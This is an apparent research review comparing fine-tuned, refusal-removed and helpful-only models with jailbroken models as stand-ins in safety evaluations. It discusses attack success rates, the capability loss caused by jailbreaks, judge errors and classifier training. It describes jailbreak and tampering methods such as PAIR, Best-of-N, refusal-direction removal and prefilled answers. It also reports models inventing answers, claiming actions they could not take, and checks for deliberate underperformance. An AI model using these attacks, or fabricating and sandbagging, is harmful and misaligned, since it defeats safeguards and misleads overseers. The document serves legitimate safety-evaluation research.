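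Che and colleagues then tried Cascade, a commercial multi-turn attack from Haize Labs. Its success did correlate with that of the tampering attacks, which is the best evidence from this experiment that tampering can rank models by their vulnerability to prompt attacks. But the tampering attacks did not tend to beat Cascade, so their success was not a reliable upper bound on that of the strongest prompt attack.

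The comparison put fine-tuning at a slight disadvantage, because the fine-tuned models answered a single message, while Cascade could respond to the model's replies. An evaluator who wanted a safer bound could hold the same kind of conversation with the fine-tuned copy.

### Stronger prompts and stronger fine-tuning

Every model in these experiments started as the same 2024 Llama model, and Che and colleagues acknowledge that other models may behave differently. *Jailbreak-Tuning* provides some evidence from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models. It compared how harmful a model's answers were when researchers used a jailbreak prompt alone and when they built the same prompt into the fine-tuning. Prompts that worked better alone also tended to work better in fine-tuning. The relationship remained after the researchers excluded prompts that scored zero alone.

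This connects the two kinds of attack, but it ranks prompts instead of models. Suppose prompt P works better than prompt Q on both models G and H, with and without fine-tuning. An evaluator wants to know whether G is easier to jailbreak than H, and can't tell from this ranking. The paper also cautions that it has few data points, particularly for prompts that have much effect on their own.

Differences in answer quality, which counts towards the StrongREJECT score, may explain part of the correlation. Requests in ciphers or less common languages appear to reduce the quality of answers, so they could score poorly in both settings even if they get past the model's refusals.

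The results give more support to treating fine-tuning as an upper bound on the success of prompt attacks. The paper tested several strong prompt attacks that it had not used in fine-tuning, including persuasive arguments and repeated random variations of a request. All scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models, while the strongest form of jailbreak-tuning reached 0.8 or more. Plain harmful fine-tuning was much weaker in some cases, with GPT-4o scoring only about 0.35, which leaves little margin over a strong prompt attack. The bound therefore depends on how well the evaluator carries out the fine-tuning, and a weak attempt could make a vulnerable model look safe.

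### The ceiling in a larger set of models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. For each model and attack, it searched for the version of the attack that gave the highest StrongREJECT score without lowering performance on a general knowledge test by more than 10%. It included no prompt attacks, so its results can't confirm or contradict the correlations that Che and colleagues found, but they do show how serious the ceiling problem is.

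After the most effective attack, every model scored above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters all scored between 0.86 and 0.90, although they had not started out equally safe. Before any tampering, for example, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 and its base version scored 0.31, partly because it was poor at following instructions. Since these models ended up within 0.04 of each other, their scores after the attack can hardly be used to rank them by their vulnerability to prompts.

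Larger models did no better in a preliminary test. After one kind of harmful fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3 scored 0.83 and the 70-billion-parameter version scored 0.93.

The limit on lost ability also affects how a bound should be interpreted. Without the limit, the attack that maximised the harmfulness score reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the knowledge test from 59% to 18%. A model this damaged may answer every request and still be of little practical use to someone with harmful aims, so its score would overstate the danger. Hossain and colleagues' limit is a sensible precaution, but it means that their scores are not the highest that tampering could achieve.

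Weaker attacks separated the models much better. When Hossain and colleagues reduced the amount of training and the share of harmful data, scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.56, depending on the model and its defence. Under the full attack, the scores were all at least 0.82. *Jailbreak-Tuning* found the same pattern when it compared attacks on Llama and Qwen models. All the attacks produced similar scores with very light or very heavy training, and the differences appeared at intermediate amounts of training.

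### Models hardened against tampering

A bound from fine-tuning is most likely to fail for models that developers have trained to resist fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning succeeds on 95% of requests to a model and the best prompt succeeds on 60%. If the developer then reduces fine-tuning's success rate to 30% but the best prompt still succeeds on 60%, the bound is 30 points too low, and the model looks much safer than it is.

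This is a realistic concern, because *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, states that the method does not explicitly optimise for resistance to jailbreak prompts. In Che and colleagues' biology experiment, TAR greatly narrowed the gap between tampering and prompt attacks, but tampering attacks were still more successful. The TAR model had also lost most of its ability to hold a conversation, which probably made it harder to attack by any means.

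Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that harmful fine-tuning isn't always the strongest attack, even among tampering attacks. In one comparison, fine-tuning succeeded on 76.6% of harmful requests to an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on 50.4% of those to a version defended with TAR. Removing the refusal direction succeeded on 99.0% and 83.0%, respectively. An evaluator who tried only fine-tuning would have greatly overestimated how much safer TAR had made the model.

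The 83.0% figure should be treated with some caution. In another experiment in the same paper, with the same benchmark and starting model, removing the refusal direction from a TAR model succeeded on only 26% of requests. That experiment counted a request as answered if any of 96 versions of the attack worked. With a single version chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. The comparison between the two attacks therefore seems to depend heavily on how the researchers trained the model and how many attempts they allowed.

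Kuo and colleagues also tried supplying the opening words of a compliant answer, which changes neither the weights nor the activations. This worked on only 9% of requests to the TAR model and 6% of requests to a model hardened by SEAM, a method that makes harmful fine-tuning damage a model's general abilities. Fine-tuning did much better on both kinds of hardened model in the other experiment, so the bound probably held here. But the researchers tried only one fixed opening and didn't try to optimise it, whereas a persistent attacker would try many. None of the three studies of hardened models shows a prompt beating fine-tuning on a refusal-trained model, but they hardly tested for this.

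*Deep Ignorance* provides the clearest case of a prompt succeeding where even a very large amount of fine-tuning fails. The models that had never learned the hazardous biology still answered questions about it well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Technically, this broke the bound, but the knowledge came from the passage, not the model. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, anyone who has the passage could read it themselves, so the failure reflects what the test measures more than a hidden danger in the model.

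Their results also support testing attacks in combination. *Circuit breaking*, a type of training that disrupts a model's processing of harmful content, stopped the filtered models from using the passage. But no model resisted fine-tuning followed by questions that included the passage, and an evaluator who tested the two attacks separately would have missed this.

Combining attacks doesn't always make them stronger, though. After Kuo and colleagues removed the refusal direction from a SEAM model, it answered 96% of AdvBench requests, but only 88% when they also supplied the opening words. For a TAR model, the same addition lowered the rate from 62% to 43%. A conservative estimate should therefore use the highest score from any attack, alone or in combination.

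### A measure that could both rank and bound

Evaluators could avoid the ceiling by gradually increasing the strength of the fine-tuning and recording when a model's safeguards fail. If D and H both eventually answer every question, but H needs only a tenth as much training as D, evaluators can rank them by the amount of training needed even though their final scores are the same. The final score would still provide the bound.

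It isn't known whether this measure would predict the success of prompt attacks. A proper test would need dozens of models from several families, with different kinds of refusal training and some hardened against tampering. Researchers would attack all of them with prompts tailored to each request, including multi-turn conversations. They would report the rank correlation and the number of models on which the bound failed, with separate figures for each family so that many versions of one model could not dominate the result.

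## Whether the harmful outputs themselves are alike

A fine-tuned model and a jailbroken one may answer the same harmful requests, but one's answers may be far more useful than the other's. Success rates don't show this difference, because many judges count a wrong answer as a success if it looks harmful enough. An evaluator measuring how much a misuser could gain needs a stand-in whose answers are about as competent as a jailbroken model's. A developer who trains a detector on a stand-in's answers also needs them to vary in form as much as jailbroken answers do.

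### Marking the answers of a jailbroken model

Judging whether weapon instructions would work takes considerable expertise. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They used school maths problems from GSM8K, competition maths problems from MATH, and biology questions from WMDP, the source of Che and colleagues' test. They gave some Llama 3.1 models a system prompt that banned the topic and fine-tuned others to refuse it. The 70-billion-parameter model refused 99.6% of GSM8K questions under the system prompt and 95.5% after fine-tuning.

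For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers relied on the model's existing refusals. They had GPT-4o reword GSM8K questions so that apples became bombs but the arithmetic stayed the same, and Claude refused 92.8% of the reworded questions. The odd wording might have made the questions harder, so they also produced harmless versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept a question only if Claude could solve its harmless version.

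Let B be the share of questions that the original model answers correctly. Let J be the share of correct answers among the questions that the jailbroken model answers at all. Then

jailbreak tax = (B − J) / B

Suppose a model correctly names the murderer in 90 of 100 detective novels. After the model is banned from naming murderers, a role-play prompt gets answers for 60 of the novels, 27 of them correct. J, the accuracy among those answers, is 27/60, or 45%, so the tax is (90 − 45)/90, or 50%. The attack success rate is 60%, but the user gets only 27 correct names from 100 requests.

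B covers all the questions, while J covers only those the attack got the model to answer. If the role-play prompt worked mostly on easy novels, the tax would be too low. This could affect the result for many-shot prompting, which succeeded on fewer than 20% of the biology questions under the system-prompt ban. Calculating B from the same questions as J would be fairer.

### How much prompt attacks reduce accuracy

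The loss of accuracy varied greatly between attacks. It was largest with PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request. PAIR reduced the 70-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy on GSM8K by up to 91% relative to the original model, from 93.9% to about 8%. Some of the rewriting may have changed the question, although Nikolić and colleagues also tried a version that told the second model not to change it.

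Fine-tuning and many-shot prompts mostly preserved accuracy. A simple instruction that cancelled the system-prompt ban did not reduce accuracy, so the ban had not damaged the model's ability. An evaluator who used the fine-tuned Llama as a stand-in would therefore overestimate the accuracy of answers under PAIR more than tenfold, but would be about right for many-shot prompts. Against Claude, PAIR and a related attack got answers more than 99% of the time, and the largest drop in accuracy from any attack was 26%.

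Newer models seem to lose much less. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models with five sets of multiple-choice science questions. They asked each question in ten ways and counted the best, as a determined attacker might. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its original accuracy, and Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort lost 7.7%. Under one automated attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, Opus 4.6 lost only 2%.

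Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement between Llama models of 8 and 405 billion parameters. The choice of attacks may explain the disagreement. All 28 jailbreaks in the later study put the question into a fixed template or code, so none uses a second model to rewrite it. Nineteen use ciphers, and Zhu and colleagues found that a model's success at decoding them correlated strongly with its accuracy (0.79). A stronger model can decode a cipher that a weaker one can't, but it probably can't recover a question that another model has rewritten badly.

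The type of task matters too, though the evidence is mixed. Averaged over the Claude models, the loss was 12.0% on WMDP's biology questions, which mostly require recall, and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires more reasoning. However, in the Llama results, the tax did not clearly increase as maths problems became harder, and Zhu and colleagues call their own pattern suggestive because it rests on only five sets of questions.

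Nikolić and colleagues ran a preliminary test on an agentic task, where a model works through many steps. They used a *helpful-only* version of Opus 4.6, meaning one without safeguards, and several jailbreaks reduced its performance by an average of 40%. This version presumably had no refusals to overcome, so the loss probably came from the complicated prompts themselves. A helpful-only stand-in could therefore greatly overstate what a jailbreak achieves on long tasks. But they mention that in an earlier benchmark, AgentHarm, the one jailbreak tested caused little loss on agentic tasks.

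The multiple-choice questions in the Claude study were harmless, so the models would have answered them without a jailbreak. The study therefore measures how much a complicated prompt interferes with answering ordinary questions, and assumes that the interference is similar for harmful ones.

### When fine-tuning damages the answers

Kabir and Tiganj provide evidence that a fine-tuned stand-in can also understate a model's capabilities. The table gives each version's accuracy on GSM8K and its results on harmful requests pooled from HarmBench and BabyBLUE, a benchmark designed to separate real harmful answers from hallucinated ones. An answer counts as valid if it also passed a check of its content.

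| Model and version | GSM8K | Requests answered | Valid share of answers | Valid answers per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 76.9 | 23% | 93% | 22% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 77.5 | 81% | 82% | 66% |
| Llama, refusal direction removed | 77.0 | 78% | 77% | 60% |
| Llama, supervised fine-tuning | 2.4 | 46% | 67% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 83.8 | 24% | 84% | 20% |
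| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 83.7 | 74% | 76% | 56% |
| Qwen, refusal direction removed | 84.7 | 69% | 78% | 54% |
| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning | 74.6 | 67% | 80% | 54% |

Supervised fine-tuning cut Llama's score on the maths problems from 76.9 to 2.4, a loss of 97%, which is larger than the loss under PAIR. Its score on a coding test fell from 68.3 to 0. The fine-tuned model gave valid answers to 31% of the harmful requests, less than half the rate of the Llama model trained by reinforcement learning. An evaluator who built only the supervised version would have seriously underestimated how much harmful information Llama could provide.

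In Qwen, by contrast, supervised fine-tuning reduced the GSM8K score by only 11%, and the resulting model's harmful answers were slightly more likely to be valid than those of the model trained by reinforcement learning. All three altered versions gave valid answers to between 54% and 56% of the requests. The claim that supervised fine-tuning produces worse harmful answers therefore depends on the Llama results alone.

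The original models have the highest valid shares in the table, but they answered fewer than a quarter of the requests. The ones they answered were probably the mildest or easiest, so the original models' shares aren't a fair standard for the altered models.

Reinforcement learning also made the models more likely to make things up. When Kabir and Tiganj asked about things that do not exist, Llama's fabrication rate rose from 16% in the original model to 97% after reinforcement learning, and Qwen's rose from 61% to 99%. The models also claimed to have completed actions for which they had no tools. This is a natural result of rewarding compliance, since a model asked to name the murderer in a nonexistent novel complies by inventing one. Supervised fine-tuning produced similar rates (98% for Llama and 97% for Qwen), while removing the refusal direction changed the rate very little for Llama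 and moderately for Qwen.

Further training can partly correct this. When the researchers rewarded models for admitting that they could not fulfil a request, the rate fell to 2% for Llama and 79% for Qwen, and the models remained willing to answer harmful requests. Anyone using such a model to generate examples of harmful text would be wise to check for invented content first. It isn't known whether prompt attacks have the same effect.

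### Why fine-tuning was harmless in one study and damaging in another

The two studies fine-tuned their models on very different answers. Nikolić and colleagues trained a model to answer questions on the banned topic properly, then tested it on that topic. The model should do well on such a test because it has just practised the topic. Kabir and Tiganj trained on answers to harmful requests, then tested ability in maths, coding and other subjects that the training did not cover.

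The refusals also differed, since the first group removed a narrow ban they had recently added, while the second had to undo the developers' own safety training. The extra training that the supervised models needed may account for some of the damage. The large difference between Llama and Qwen also suggests that the damage from supervised fine-tuning varies.

Training on harmful answers does not necessarily ruin a model. The models Yang and colleagues fine-tuned in 2023 mostly kept their general ability. The damage therefore seems more likely to come from the style of the answers and the amount of training than from the harmful content.

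A direct test would start from one model that refuses maths questions. Researchers would fine-tune one copy on correct maths answers and another on harmful answers without maths, then use prompt attacks on the unchanged model. All three would answer the same questions. A low score for the second copy alone would mean the choice of training data explains the conflict. Comparing each copy's score with the score under prompt attacks would show which copy was the better stand-in.

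Until someone runs such a test, evaluators can at least check whether a stand-in has kept the original model's general ability. The supervised Llama model would fail this check. Hossain and colleagues' limit on how much general knowledge a model could lose would also have excluded many badly damaged models, although a knowledge test might not detect the loss of a skill such as coding.

### When a judge flags the wrong answers

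Real harmful requests rarely have an answer key, so researchers depend on judges, and a judge may be much less accurate on jailbroken models than on fine-tuned ones. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) studies *Best-of-N* jailbreaking, which tries random variations of a request until one succeeds. In the experiment where Biroli checked the judges, the variations came from adding random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. Two automated judges labelled the same four million answers, each at most 96 tokens long, and Biroli labelled 500 of them without seeing the judges' verdicts.

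Of the answers flagged by the first judge, Granite Guardian, 14% were actually harmful (uncertainty range 9% to 23%), compared with 79% (70% to 86%) for the HarmBench classifier. Biroli counted an answer as harmful even if it gave only a partial or degraded version of the requested content, so Granite's low figure is not due to an especially strict definition.

HarmBench's classifier wrongly flagged fewer harmless answers than Granite but missed more harmful ones. Of the harmful answers that at least one judge flagged, it flagged 30% and Granite flagged 85%. Both figures leave out harmful answers that neither judge flagged. Biroli checked a sample of 96 answers that both judges had passed and found 3 harmful ones. If the same proportion held across all of the roughly 3.8 million answers that both passed, the judges would have missed about 119,000 harmful answers, compared with about 29,000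 that at least one of them flagged. On this estimate, Granite flagged 17% of all the harmful answers and HarmBench's classifier flagged 6%.

Three answers are a weak basis for such a large number. The range for the proportion is 1% to 9%, but even 1% would mean about 38,000 missed answers.

The estimate also implies that about 3.7% of all the answers were harmful, which is close to the 4.4% that Granite flagged. Granite may have flagged mostly the wrong answers and still, by luck, given nearly the right success rate. That might be good enough for a researcher who only wants a rate, but one who used Granite to collect examples of harmful text would end up with a mostly harmless dataset.

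Such errors affect results for fine-tuned and jailbroken models differently. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 4% of harmless ones. If 90% of a fine-tuned model's answers are harmful, then 99.5% of the flagged answers are harmful. If a weak jailbreak makes only 1% of answers harmful, then only 18.5% of the flagged answers are harmful. A researcher who checked the judge only on the fine-tuned model would not notice this problem. Biroli's results follow the same pattern. On the 20 requests hardest to jailbreak, only 2 of the 97 answers that only Granite flagged were harmful.

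### How developers use models without safeguards

AI companies test models without safeguards to find out what someone could gain by misusing a model if every protection failed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a test of one such model, a helpful-only version. These versions are useful because a refusal reveals little about whether a model can do a task. For example, when Anthropic tested whether Opus 5 could run an influence campaign on its own, the fully trained model refused, while the helpful-only version tried but fell well short of the ability needed.

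The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 did better on Anthropic's influence test, scoring in the range associated with a higher level of concern about manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to tell strong models apart, and its targets were simulated people. A more realistic stand-in would not have solved either problem.

The phrase "without safeguards" can be misleading. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but Mythos has fewer restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. The system card describes Mythos as having no safeguards, yet Mythos still refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Its results are a good measure of what the model can do when it cooperates, but only the helpful-only version can provide an upper bound on tasks it refuses. Anthropic also reported cybersecurity results for Opus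 4.8 without safeguards. Outside evaluators of Fable and Mythos could receive versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both.

A helpful-only model might still refuse or deliberately do badly, which would make the bound too low. Anthropic checked for this in its dangerous-capability tests, according to *Claude Opus 4.6*, a newsletter article by thezvi that quotes Anthropic's system card. Anthropic sampled 1,000 transcripts from several versions of Opus 4.6, including a helpful-only one, and had another Claude model look for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low effort.

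OpenAI used a similar approach before releasing gpt-oss, a model with public weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its score on general science questions. They then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Since anyone can fine-tune a model with public weights, the altered gpt-oss was an example of the attack that worried OpenAI, as well as a stand-in for a jailbroken model.

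On one test of written biology answers, the released model scored 0 because it refused, while the fine-tuned one did better than human experts. It improved partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that even after this training, the model did not reach the company's "High" capability level for biology and chemistry or for cybersecurity.

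Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3. They treated the helpful-only version as an upper bound on what someone could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful task into harmless questions. For this purpose, the helpful-only version only has to be at least as capable as o3 would be under the best attack, even if its answers differ from jailbroken ones in style or typical quality and it fails by a different internal process. It meets this requirement only if removing the safeguards did not damage the model, so the check on general science questions was important.

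The comparison with other companies' open models was less even. Some of those models also refused on the test with written answers, and the researchers got past the refusals with jailbreaks and repeated attempts instead of fine-tuning. If the jailbreaks reduced the quality of the answers, the other models' scores were too low and gpt-oss looked like a bigger advance than it was. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the other models' worst-case abilities. This error would make a decision about releasing gpt-oss more cautious.

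An upper bound can still be a poor forecast of the harm from ordinary misuse, because attacks can fail or produce worse answers. How much this reduces the harm depends on the model, the jailbreak and the task. But Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on a loss of capability when they argue that a model is safe. This seems right, because the most dangerous users would choose the attacks that reduce capability the least. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to versions without safety training, so that researchers can measure the loss of capability on harmful tasks.

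### What a detector needs from its training examples

A developer could also use the text of a harmful-output model to train an *output classifier*, a separate model that blocks harmful answers before they reach the user. For this use, the text needs to resemble the answers of jailbroken models. Otherwise the classifier may miss those answers, even if the harmful-output model gives an upper bound on what jailbroken models can do.

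In the answers that Huang and colleagues collected for SafeAligner, the harmful ones are so much longer than the safe ones that a classifier trained on them could do very well by measuring length alone. It might then block a long explanation of how to prune roses and pass a dangerous one-sentence answer. If the harmful examples came from the damaged Llama model, the classifier might also learn to treat garbled text as a sign of harm and miss a harmful answer that was clear and competent.

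Jailbroken answers come in many more forms than those of fine-tuned models. A harmful answer may be part of a story or follow an apparent refusal, and at least eight of the 28 jailbreaks in the Claude study also disguise the answer, for example by encoding it. A model fine-tuned on plain questions and direct answers would be unlikely to write any of these.

Even so, a good classifier can stop a wide range of attacks. Zhu and colleagues tested their jailbreaks on Anthropic's deployed classifier with 25 harmful biology requests, and most of the jailbreaks rarely got through. The clearest exception was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which got through in 92% to 100% of attempts. But the classifier scored the request and the answer together, so it may have detected many of the attacks from the request. Detecting them from the answer alone would be harder.

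A developer could get both competence and variety by giving real jailbreak prompts to a helpful-only model. The model would rarely refuse, and the prompts would lead it to answer in the forms that jailbreaks produce. The developer could train one classifier on these answers, another on the model's answers to plain requests, and a third on answers from successful jailbreaks, with the same number of examples for each. People would label a separate set of jailbroken answers, including many harmless ones, and the developer would compare how many harmful answers each classifier caught at the same rate of false alarms. This set should include types of jailbreak absent from all three classifiers' training data.
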